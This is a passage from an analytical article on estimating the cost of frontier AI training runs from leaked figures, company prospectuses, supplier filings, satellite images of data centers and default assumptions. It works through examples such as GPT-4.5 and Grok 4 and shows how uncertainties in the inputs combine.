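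That is 8 times the $63 million estimate in the GPT-4 leak and almost 13 times Cottier and colleagues' $40 million. Most of the gap comes from OpenAI's spending on other work. In 2022 it also released the image generator DALL-E 2, the speech recognition model Whisper and ChatGPT, and it served paying GPT-3 customers. At a dollar per chip-hour, the 54 to 60 million chip-hours implied by the leak would have cost only 13 or 14% of the $416 million. Multiplying by 2.2 to include GPT-4's development raises this to about 30%, and multiplying by 4, the top of Cottier and colleagues' range, raises it to a little more than half.

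There is a reasonable argument for the higher figure. Developers get low prices by committing to rent chips for years, and they can't return the chips when a training run ends. On this view, the cost of creating a frontier model should include all the hardware the developer had to secure. Half a billion dollars is then plausible, since Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's chips cost $800 million to acquire.

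The trouble is that the same chips go on to train other models and serve users. If GPT-4 bears the whole cost of the hardware, every later model trained on it looks almost free. Read this way, the half billion is a purchase cost, not the cost of a run. (OpenAI's $416 million doesn't actually measure the hardware. It was one year's bill for computing and data, and its closeness to the price of a cluster is a coincidence.)

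In a 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic reportedly told investors that its next model would cost about $1 billion, for an amount of computing similar to GPT-4's. That is 16 times the leaked estimate of GPT-4's cost. Anthropic may have included several years of chip rental, staff and experiments, as well as the training run.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), so none of its training runs that began and ended that year could have cost $1 billion. Epoch AI also finds that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, which would put it at roughly $1.7 billion in 2024. A $1 billion run that year would have taken more than half of that.

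### OpenAI's computing in 2024

The most detailed top-down estimate so far is Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending. OpenAI gave investors financial documents that September, and journalists at The Information and The New York Times saw them. The documents put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research computing at $1 billion, amortized over "multiple years".

Epoch AI assumed that the $1 billion was half of a bill that OpenAI spread over two years, which would put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the spending on both and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D). These figures reflect cloud prices because OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024.

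Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each model that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to March 2025, a period that allows for a delay between training and release. It attributed the rest of the $5 billion to experiments, other research and unreleased models. It couldn't calculate the cost of the final runs by subtracting the other costs from the total, because the documents didn't include the cost of experiments.

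The middle of Epoch AI's ranges puts GPT-4.5's final training run at about $400 million, based on the likely size, run time and price of its cluster. The final runs for GPT-4o and its various updates, GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo and the o-series reasoning models add about $60 million, assuming 40% utilization and about $2 per chip-hour. This gives an estimated total of roughly $450 million, or 9% of OpenAI's spending on R&D computing.

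The two-year schedule is a guess. OpenAI might have spread the research bill over three or five years, or the $1 billion in the documents might be the whole bill. The year's charge might also have included part of the bill for 2023, in which case OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research in 2024. The "tripled" row below assumes that research spending grew threefold from 2023 to 2024, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how fast OpenAI's compute spending grows.

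| How to read the $1 billion | Research computing bought in 2024 | All R&D computing | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the whole bill | $1 billion | $4 billion | 11% |
| Two years, research spending tripled since 2023 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 10% |
| Two years, all bought in 2024 (Epoch AI) | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9% |
| Three years, all bought in 2024 | $3 billion | $6 billion | 8% |
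| Five years, all bought in 2024 | $5 billion | $8 billion | 6% |

The schedule makes little difference to the conclusion. GPT-4.5's cost matters much more, because it is very uncertain and makes up most of the final-run total. The final runs would cost about $1.7 billion, a third of the $5 billion, if every input were at the high end of Epoch AI's ranges, and about $140 million, or 3%, if every input were at the low end. Either extreme is unlikely, since every input would have to be off in the same direction.

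By the central estimates, OpenAI spent 11 times as much on R&D computing as on final runs, whereas Cottier and colleagues' multiplier for development ranges only from 1.2 to 4. An analyst who had only the $5 billion figure and divided it by the median multiplier of 2.2 would estimate that the final runs cost $2.3 billion, five times the estimate from Epoch AI's inputs. Dividing by 4, the top of the range, would still give $1.25 billion.

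The two ratios aren't comparable, because OpenAI's R&D spending covers the whole company, including abandoned runs and work on models it released after March 2025. Multiplying GPT-4.5's $400 million by 11 would put its development cost at $4.4 billion, leaving almost nothing for OpenAI's other work.

The 2024 figures come from documents written in September, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion and its large losses, which fit a computing bill of around $6 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50%, which is also plausible. These checks support the total, but they don't test how it is split between training and research, which matters more for estimating the cost of a run.

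### Two Chinese developers' prospectuses

The first prospectuses from developers of large language models came from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI found that both reported R&D computing separately from the cost of serving users. It also assembled figures for Anthropic in 2025 from leaks reported by The Information.

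These let readers compare how much different companies spend on serving, which is the first item to subtract. The row for Anthropic in 2026 comes from its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

| Company and period | R&D computing | Serving users | Serving as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (leaked) | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
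| Anthropic, 2025 (leaked) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (filed) | More than $4.5 billion | Less than $3 billion | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 (filed) | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 (filed) | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The share ranges from 5 to 40%, so an analyst can't apply one company's figure to another. Zhipu spent almost seven times its $27 million revenue on R&D computing in those six months, so it had few customers to serve relative to its research. A company with a popular product and modest research would have a much higher share.

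The leaked figures for Anthropic also need more interpretation than the others. The Information reported a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies that providing the service cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI treats all of that as inference computing, though some of it may be customer support or other costs. It also counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as R&D computing. Epoch AI calls its figures for the company "somewhat speculative".

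For the two Chinese companies, the first subtraction requires no guessing, but the second is as hard as ever. MiniMax's $142 million is a very loose upper bound on the cost of any of its runs in those nine months. The company released its M1 model in June 2025 and put the cost of the reinforcement learning stage at $0.53 million, which is 0.4% of its R&D computing for the period. An analyst can't determine from the prospectus figure whether M1's earlier training cost $5 million or $50 million.

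### OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-2026, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. The writer Ed Zitron reported on them, and the Financial Times verified the figures in June. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes the accounts. OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, an operating loss of about $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors.

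Half of $34 billion is $17 billion, which is close to the $16.7 billion in 2025 compute spending implied by testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI cites his testimony that the company's compute spending for 2026 would be $50 billion, triple the 2025 amount.

The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft exclude the computing it bought from other suppliers in 2025 but include Microsoft's share of its revenue, and these differences partly offset each other. Brockman was also speaking in round numbers. "Triple" could easily mean 2.7 or 3.3 times, which would put the 2025 figure between $15 billion and $18.5 billion.

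The $17 billion total is too large an upper bound on one run to show whether a model cost $100 million or $1 billion. Audited accounts are far more reliable than the 2022 projection, but the company has grown so much that the total is now even further from the cost of a run.

OpenAI's net loss is an even worse guide to the cost of a training run. It was $60.4 billion in 2025, about $40 billion more than the operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes and similar investments, which a company has to record at a higher value when its worth rises. That increase counts as a loss, even though it isn't money OpenAI spent.

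### What does Anthropic's prospectus add?

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document US companies publish before they first sell shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), that expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025.

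The $8.945 billion combines training, research and serving. Anthropic gives some idea of the split, and Downing reports that most of the money went to R&D, with an estimated less than a third spent on serving Claude's customers. The filing therefore allows a rough version of the first subtraction, which leaves at least $4.5 billion for R&D, and perhaps about $6 billion. That amount still combines final training runs with the rest of Anthropic's research work.

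The filing seems to contain no cost for any single model. The computing expenses that EconoTimes and other news outlets reported from it all cover the whole company, and they would surely have reported an official cost for a Claude model if the filing gave one.

To estimate the cost of the final runs, an analyst therefore has to choose a ratio of total R&D computing spending to final-run spending. If Anthropic spent $6 billion on R&D computing in those six months, a ratio of 1.2 implies that its final runs cost $5 billion, and a ratio of 4 implies $1.5 billion. The ratio of 11 from OpenAI's 2024 figures implies about $540 million. The highest of these estimates is about nine times the lowest, and none is obviously wrong.

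The analyst must then divide the result among models, which is difficult because separate products may share training. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the two products share most or all of their training. Other releases may be updates that needed little further training. One model accounted for almost 90% of OpenAI's final-run total, so dividing that total equally among the models would have been badly misleading.

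The total does at least limit what a single run could have cost. Anthropic spent less than $10 billion, the figure in Amodei's invented example, on all its computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so it can't have spent that much on a run that began and ended in those six months.

Anthropic's compute spending grew so fast that the choice of period matters a great deal. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts second-quarter spending at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. The first amendment to the S-1, filed on November 2, added the third quarter, for which Sacra gives a figure of $9.863 billion, nearly three times the first quarter's. A run from February to May would span the first two quarters, and nobody outside the company knows the actual dates.

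The amendment also shows that Anthropic pays very different prices for similar computing. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the main reason was $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year ones. The short-term computing made up about half of the quarter's computing bill.

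Two identical training runs in the same quarter could have had quite different costs, depending on which contracts supplied the chips. An analyst also can't easily convert Anthropic's spending into chip-hours using a single market price. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much more the short-term computing costs or whether it used that computing to train models or to serve them.

Accounts will also become harder to compare over time. Forlini describes a plan, Anthropic Direct, under which partners will secure land and power and manage data centers while Anthropic leases the computing in them for $125.2 billion over five years. As Anthropic moves from cloud contracts to such leases, the same line in its accounts will correspond less closely to a cloud provider's hourly price.

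### Commitments are not costs

The largest numbers in the filing are the least useful for estimating the cost of a training run. The S-1 lists $542 billion to $567 billion in future compute and infrastructure commitments, and Forlini's headline presents these as a plan to spend "up to $567 billion on compute". The amendment, filed a week later, put all purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

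According to Sacra, about half of the $895.4 billion falls due before 2031 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The money will pay for chips, most of them not yet made, that will train many models and serve many customers.

Projections often combine training and serving in the same way. In *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*, Muppidi reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $235 billion through 2028 to train and run its models. To estimate the cost of training a single model from that total, an analyst would have to assume how much goes to serving, how much to experiments and how many models OpenAI will train.

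### What suppliers' filings reveal

Part of a developer's spending appears in the documents of companies it pays. In its prospectus, filed before Anthropic's, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity in two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share offerings, asked SpaceX in a letter whether it had considered filing the agreement itself as a material contract.

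This figure is useful because it comes from the other party to the contract. At the full rate, the contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter, which would be 38% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026. It may also account for much of the $5.0 billion in short-term commitments, because either side can easily cancel. That is a guess, and Anthropic signed further deals with SpaceX between May and October. Forlini values all the deals together at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

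A supplier's filing is most useful when it names a cluster whose chips outsiders can count. They can then divide the monthly payment by the number of chips and by the roughly 730 hours in a month to get a price per chip-hour, which leaks about hardware usually lack. If the contract covered 500,000 chips, a number invented for this example, Anthropic would be paying $3.42 per chip-hour. Twice as many chips would halve that price. Outsiders still can't tell from the payment whether Anthropic used the chips to train a model or to run one.

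Most suppliers disclose much less. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google includes its Anthropic contract in a total for all its cloud customers, without naming Anthropic. Broadcom, which guarantees $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases, referred to Anthropic only as "a customer" in its filing but named it in a press release. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion but didn't mention Anthropic in its 2026 filings. Adding up suppliers' disclosures would therefore miss many of the developer's costs, including some of the largest.

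### How did leaked figures compare with later accounts?

Anthropic's filing makes it possible to check some earlier leaks and projections. They hold up well for revenue and less well for costs.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Filed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.5 billion (leaked projection, December 2025) | $4.585 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion (press report, October 2026) | $16.956 billion |
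| Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, same quarter | 11% (same press report) | 15% |
| Anthropic's computing, 2025 | $6.8 billion (leaks, as interpreted by Epoch AI) | $4.381 billion for the first nine months |

The first leaked figure was within 2% of the filed one, but it was a projection Anthropic made in December, when the year was almost over. The third-quarter figures come from a Bloomberg report that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a few days before the amendment. Bloomberg's revenue figure was within 1% of the filed one, but it reported a margin of 11%, compared with 15% in the filing. That lowers the implied adjusted operating profit from $2.5 billion to about $1.8 billion. Either Bloomberg's source had preliminary numbers or the two margins exclude different costs.

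Anthropic's filed figure for computing spending in 2025 covers only the first nine months. The leaked full-year total of $6.8 billion would mean that it spent $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. It spent $2.0 billion in the third quarter, found by subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month one, and about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The implied fourth-quarter figure falls between these, so the leak was probably close. This supports the total but not Epoch AI's division of it between R&D and serving.

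Projections made further ahead were less accurate. In April 2026, the newsletter Tech Brew, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models (Kim, 2026). If that total includes Brockman's $50 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion. It had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. At the third quarter's rate, it would spend about $29 billion over the year, almost twice the projection.

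That was an underestimate, but Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck gave a figure for one model that was more than twice what the whole company spent on compute that year. Figures in early documents can be far too low or far too high because they depend on how much money a company later raises and how quickly it gains customers.

### Which documents deserve the most trust?

A filed prospectus is the most reliable of these documents because independent auditors check the annual accounts and investors can sue over false statements. But the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard statement that the regulator, the SEC, has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. It also states that the information is incomplete and may change, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, repeats this.

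Rijo points out that the figures in Anthropic's prospectus for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited. So are its quarterly computing expenses for 2026, the most recent evidence an analyst has. These figures are still much more reliable than a leak, but an audit could change them. The estimate that less than a third of the computing served customers also depends on how Anthropic assigns shared chips to different uses.

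Leaked audited accounts come next. Auditors checked them in the same way, and the Financial Times verified OpenAI's figures. But outsiders usually get only some of the totals, without the notes that define them. Those notes might show, for example, whether OpenAI counts the cost of answering free users' questions as a cost of revenue or as something else, which can matter as much to a top-down estimate as the total.

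A leaked projection is less reliable than final accounts because it covers months that haven't happened yet. A projection made in December for the same year is nearly as good as final accounts, and OpenAI's September 2024 documents had to project only one quarter. A projection for the year after next is mostly a plan. Analysts should record the document's date beside the figure and note which months had already passed.

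The pitch deck is the least reliable of these documents because nobody audits it and a company writes it to raise money. Yet Anthropic's 2023 deck is the only one of them that gives a cost for a particular model. The prospectuses and audited accounts are more trustworthy, but the computing costs that analysts have taken from them are for whole companies.

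## How are missing hardware, run time and prices filled in?

Company accounts rarely reveal what one training run cost, so analysts usually have to estimate it from chip-hours and prices, guessing any figures that nobody has leaked or published. They use default assumptions to keep these guesses consistent across many models. The defaults below come from Epoch AI's database documentation and from Cottier and colleagues' appendix on their cost model.

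| Missing input | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | What the developer would have used that year, such as the current TPU for a Google model | A developer usually has few types of chip to choose from |
| Utilization | 30 to 50% | Typical of large training runs |
| Number format | 32-bit before 2019, 16-bit for later models from large companies | Common practice at the time |
| Run time | About 33 days | Median of the known run times in the study's data |
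| End of training | 60 days before publication | Time to evaluate the model and write the paper |
| Cloud provider | The developer's partner, such as Microsoft for OpenAI | Partners are the likeliest suppliers |
| Price per chip-hour | The provider's price for a three-year commitment | Closest on average to privately negotiated prices, even for shorter rentals |

The number format is how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips do more operations per second with fewer bits, so the format determines which peak speed to use in the calculation.

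### Which defaults change the answer most?

Cottier and colleagues found that their amortized estimates depend most on hardware prices and the number of chip-hours. They consider GPU prices accurate to within a factor of two and chip-hours to within a factor of three. Defaults that affect either quantity can therefore change the estimate a lot, while other defaults have little effect.

The dates are among the assumptions that have little effect on the cost estimates, because they mainly determine how much value the chips had lost before training. When Cottier and colleagues tried other reasonable dates, estimated costs fell by 4% or rose by 10% on average. They knew that GPT-4's training ended in August 2022. The 60-day default would have put the end in January 2023, but the five extra months of depreciation would have lowered the hardware cost by only about an eighth.

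The 33-day default is also harmless when the analyst uses it only to date the hardware. But an analyst who knows the number of chips and not the run time may multiply the chip count by the default to get chip-hours, and any error in the run time then changes the cost estimate by the same proportion. According to the leak, GPT-4's run took 90 to 100 days, so using 33 days would have cut its estimated cost by about two-thirds. The 33-day median comes from models published before 2024, and training times have been growing about 1.2-fold a year.

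The usual range for utilization changes the cost by a factor of 1.7 from end to end, but it doesn't suit every run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for Chinese models trained on H800 chips. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, so it spends more time waiting. (DeepSeek-V3, at about 35%, is at the top of that range.)

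Utilization is lower still in reinforcement learning, because much of the time goes to generating answers. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives a range of 5 to 20%, but its appendix gives 1 to 10%. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning would cost about three times as much under the appendix's range. The discrepancy matters more as developers use a larger share of their training compute for reinforcement learning.

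A wrong assumption about number format affects the cost estimate when the analyst starts from FLOP, but not when the developer reports chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit arithmetic unless the developer states otherwise. Using their 8-bit speed instead would lower the estimated cost by about 35%, and Epoch AI assumes in its data center documentation that most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. The developers of MedBERT, a model for medical records, reported a week of training on one V100 chip but not the number format. Epoch AI notes that this makes the compute uncertain by a factor of four, but the cost is still that of 168 chip-hours.

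Mistakes about the chip type partly cancel out in the cost estimate. An H100 has 3.2 times the 16-bit peak speed of an A100, so an analyst who assumes H100s when the developer used A100s will get too few chip-hours. But H100s cost more to rent. If an A100 costs $1 an hour and an H100 costs $2, the cost estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.6.

Prices don't cancel out in this way, and price data are sparse. Cottier and colleagues had 90 rental prices to cover eight years and up to 24 types of chip. When they had no price for the right chip, provider and date, they used the price for the nearest date or a similar chip.

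Sometimes a developer discloses so little that the analyst has to assume a range for the compute itself. Denain and Wu did this for Hailuo 02, a video generator from MiniMax, and estimated that its final training run cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They defended the estimate partly by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. Revenue share is weak evidence for the cost of a run, and the Hailuo figures strongly affect the share of MiniMax's research and development compute that went to final runs. That share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% when the Hailuo models are excluded.

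### GPT-4.5 from three ranges

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training cost at about $400 million by multiplying the number of chips, the run time and the price, all of which are uncertain. It gave each input a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size | 40,000 H100s | 63,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate |
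| Run time | 90 days | 122 days | 165 days | Training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3 | A general market price of about $2 |
| **Cost** | **$130 million** | **$390 million** | **$1.19 billion** | |

The middle column is not part of Epoch AI's table. It assumes that each input has a log-normal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be half the median as twice the median. The median is then the square root of the low figure times the high one. For the cluster, that is √(40,000 × 100,000) ≈ 63,000. The middle figures give 185 million chip-hours:

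63,246 chips × 121.9 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.19 billion. If the inputs are independent, this range covers about 97% of the possibilities, even though each input's own range covers only 80%. The chance that all three inputs are at or below their low figures is one in a thousand. The cost could also fall below $130 million in other ways, for example with a very small cluster and an average price, but the total chance of a cost below $130 million is still only about 1.4%.

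To get an 80% range for the cost, the analyst has to allow for errors that offset each other. The true cluster size could be higher or lower than its median by a factor of 1.58, the run time by 1.35 and the price by 1.41. Multiplying these factors gives 3.0 and the same wide range as before, because it assumes all three errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the analyst can instead add the squares of the factors' logarithms, take the square root and convert back from logarithms, which gives a combined factor of 1.9. Dividing and multiplying $390 million by 1.9 gives a range of roughly $205 million to $750 million.

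This range assumes that the inputs are independent, but they may not be. OpenAI might have used a larger cluster to finish sooner, in which case a higher chip count goes with a shorter run time and the range should be narrower. If a large run also meant paying extra for scarce chips, the range should be wider.

Epoch AI ran its own version of the calculation in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and the published results agree well with the figures above. Denain and Wu report that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development computing for 2024, or $480 million. The middle figures give a total of about $450 million. Epoch AI's total is slightly higher, as expected from a simulation, because a few of the smaller models have very wide ranges, and their occasional high values raise the median of the sum.

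Epoch AI's article on GPT-5's training compute is less consistent. It uses $200 million as an illustrative pre-training cost for GPT-4.5, just below the 80% range, but a footnote to the same sentence gives the model's cost as slightly below $500 million.

The default run time would have caused a much larger error. With 33 days instead of 122, the estimate for GPT-4.5 drops to $106 million, less than the product of the three low figures.

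The cluster size contributes the most uncertainty. If someone learned that OpenAI used exactly 63,000 chips, the 80% range would narrow to about $250–620 million. Learning the exact run time would narrow it only to about $220–700 million.

### What can outsiders see of a cluster?

A company can keep its chips secret more easily than the equipment that cools them. Large AI data centers produce so much heat that they usually need rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, and satellite images show these units and their fans. Epoch AI estimates how much heat the units can remove from their type, number and size. This gives the IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. The number of chips follows from it:

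Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. The rest of the server multiplies this by about 1.82, and other computing equipment adds 14%. A building with 40 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 27,500 H100s. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, a July 2026 record of the Arizona site, lists the first building at 40 megawatts and 29,000 chips.

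Epoch AI often uses a default for the chip type too, based on which chips the owner was buying. It assumes that the chips went into use about three months after the sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

Permits provide a check on the images. Data centers need permits to run backup generators, which pollute the air, and these permits usually list the number of generators and their capacity. Epoch AI's cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for a Google site in Omaha, almost exactly what Epoch AI calculated from the water flow in a permit. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building's total power at between 139 and 190 megawatts.

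The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Permits describe plans that may change, and some Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

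The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. However, reports about the images may not be independent of each other. The Federation's study, for example, draws on Epoch AI's data center project.

### Was the Arizona site big enough for GPT-4.5?

The newer record of the Goodyear site casts some doubt on the cluster size in the GPT-4.5 estimate. According to Epoch AI, the site operated only one building from April 2023 until January 2025, with computing power equal to 29,000 H100s. GPT-4.5's probable training run falls entirely within that period, and 29,000 is well below the low figure of 40,000. With the same run time and price, 29,000 chips would put the cost at $180 million.

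The true number may well have been higher. A typical error, a factor of 1.4, would raise 29,000 to about 41,000, just inside the original range. The opening date of the second building is also uncertain. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) write in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that Microsoft completed it in 2024 and filled it with H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. If it opened early enough, OpenAI could have used the equivalent of about 58,000 H100s, and the estimate would be $360 million.

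OpenAI also used chips outside that cluster. A technical note on the model, *GPT-4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the computing the company needed "was not available as part of one cluster". The other chips might have been in a separate building on the same site, which could count as its own cluster, or in another state. If they were in another state, even an accurate count of the chips in Arizona would be too low for GPT-4.5.

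The opposite error is at least as likely at a large site, because images can't show which model its owner or tenant trained there, for how long, or on what share of the chips. Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of the Goodyear site and notes in its documentation that rental arrangements for a particular data center are often secret. Power capacity shows how much the equipment can draw, but not what it was doing on a given day.

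Microsoft's own use of the site shows how misleading its size can be. In May 2026 the company indicated that it had trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 at Goodyear, which by then had the equivalent of 205,000 H100s. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the pre-training used about 8,000 GB200 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the run used around a tenth of the site's computing power. (The name GB200 can also refer to a unit with two such chips, which would make it a fifth.)

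Suppose Microsoft AI had disclosed nothing, and an analyst assumed that the model used the whole site for the default 33 days. The analyst would estimate 162 million H100-hours. The model actually has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. That training takes 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 5 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, so the analyst's estimate for this part of the training would be more than 30 times too high.

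The gap between what a site can do and what one training run needs is growing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates how many runs of that scale the largest site could complete in a month if several ran at once, and expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to complete more than 225 by the end of 2027. Physical evidence is therefore better for setting an upper limit on a run's cost than for estimating that cost, and even the limit holds only if the developer used no other sites.

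### Grok 4

xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is a recent case in which analysts based a cost on what they knew about a cluster. xAI trained it on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. Epoch AI estimated that the model took 246 million H100-hours, starting from details of how xAI had trained Grok 3 and assuming how much it had scaled up.

Epoch AI then priced those 246 million chip-hours in two ways. It multiplied them by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, which gave a median of $490 million. It also calculated an amortized cost, including electricity, which came to $490 million too. Because both calculations use the same number of hours, their agreement supports the price of about $2 per chip-hour but not the 246 million figure.

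The range of rental prices is also narrow. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, the same chip-hours would cost between $370 million and $740 million. Epoch AI warns that the number of chip-hours is quite uncertain because it depends largely on public statements from xAI that are "often vague".

Evidence about the cluster can at least test whether 246 million chip-hours were possible. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 102 days to supply them, and one of 200,000 would need 51. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 250 megawatts over 51 days. Colossus ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time, so an analyst could count the turbines in aerial images and check whether they could have supplied that much power. If they couldn't, the run must have taken longer or used fewer chip-hours.

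## How are estimates graded by confidence, and how do errors combine?

DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3, while Epoch AI had to estimate Grok 4's from vague public statements. In a table of training costs, the two dollar figures would look equally reliable. Epoch AI's database shows the difference by giving each model a confidence grade. The grades cover only compute, so an analyst judging a cost estimate also has to allow for uncertainty in prices.

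### What the grades mean

Epoch AI defines each grade as a 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten.

| Grade | 90% interval | When Epoch AI assigns it | Epoch AI's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within about 3 times, either way | The developer reported the value or every input to it, or the only assumption is a minor one | A run with known hardware and run time but no utilization figure |
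| Likely | Within 10 times | The details are more ambiguous | MedBERT, whose developers didn't report the number format |
| Speculative | Within about 31 times | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs | GPT-4 |

In orders of magnitude, the intervals extend 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in each direction.

A missing utilization figure adds little error to an estimate. If the true figure is in the usual range of 30 to 50%, an analyst who assumes 39% will be wrong by a factor of 1.3 at most. The error can be much larger when developers say only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, as some do, according to Epoch AI.

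Epoch AI's grades don't seem to follow strictly from the width of the interval. In its MedBERT example, the unknown number format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, so an estimate in the middle of that range would be off by at most a factor of two. That is narrow enough for Confident, but Epoch AI uses the example to illustrate Likely, apparently because the analyst has to guess something that the developers could have reported.

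Each record gets a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on the most uncertain of the three and ignoring blank fields. A model with precisely reported compute but a guessed dataset size can therefore be graded Speculative, which would lead someone interested only in its cost to trust the compute figure too little.

The intervals are wide because they have to contain the true value nine times in ten, but most errors should be much smaller than the intervals allow. If the errors are log-normal, half of the Speculative values are within a factor of about 4 of the truth, and half of the Confident values within a factor of 1.6.

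### From compute to dollars

Cottier and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the uncertainty in dollar costs. They gave each input a range. For example, they calculated from Nvidia's prices that a complete server costs 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as its chips, then widened this range to 1.3 to 2.1 to be safe. The simulation drew a random value for each input, calculated the cost, and repeated this many times. Cottier and colleagues divided the results by their median and took the middle 90%.

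| Quantity | Models trained on GPUs | Models trained on TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware purchase cost | 0.5 to 2 times the estimate | 0.2 to 4 times |
| Amortized cost with energy | 0.3 to 4 times | 0.2 to 5 times |

The ranges for TPUs are wider because Cottier and colleagues consider their estimate of a TPU's cost accurate only to within a factor of four.

The rule for independent errors, used above for GPT-4.5, gives nearly the same answer without a simulation:

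Total error = √(error₁² + error₂² + ...)

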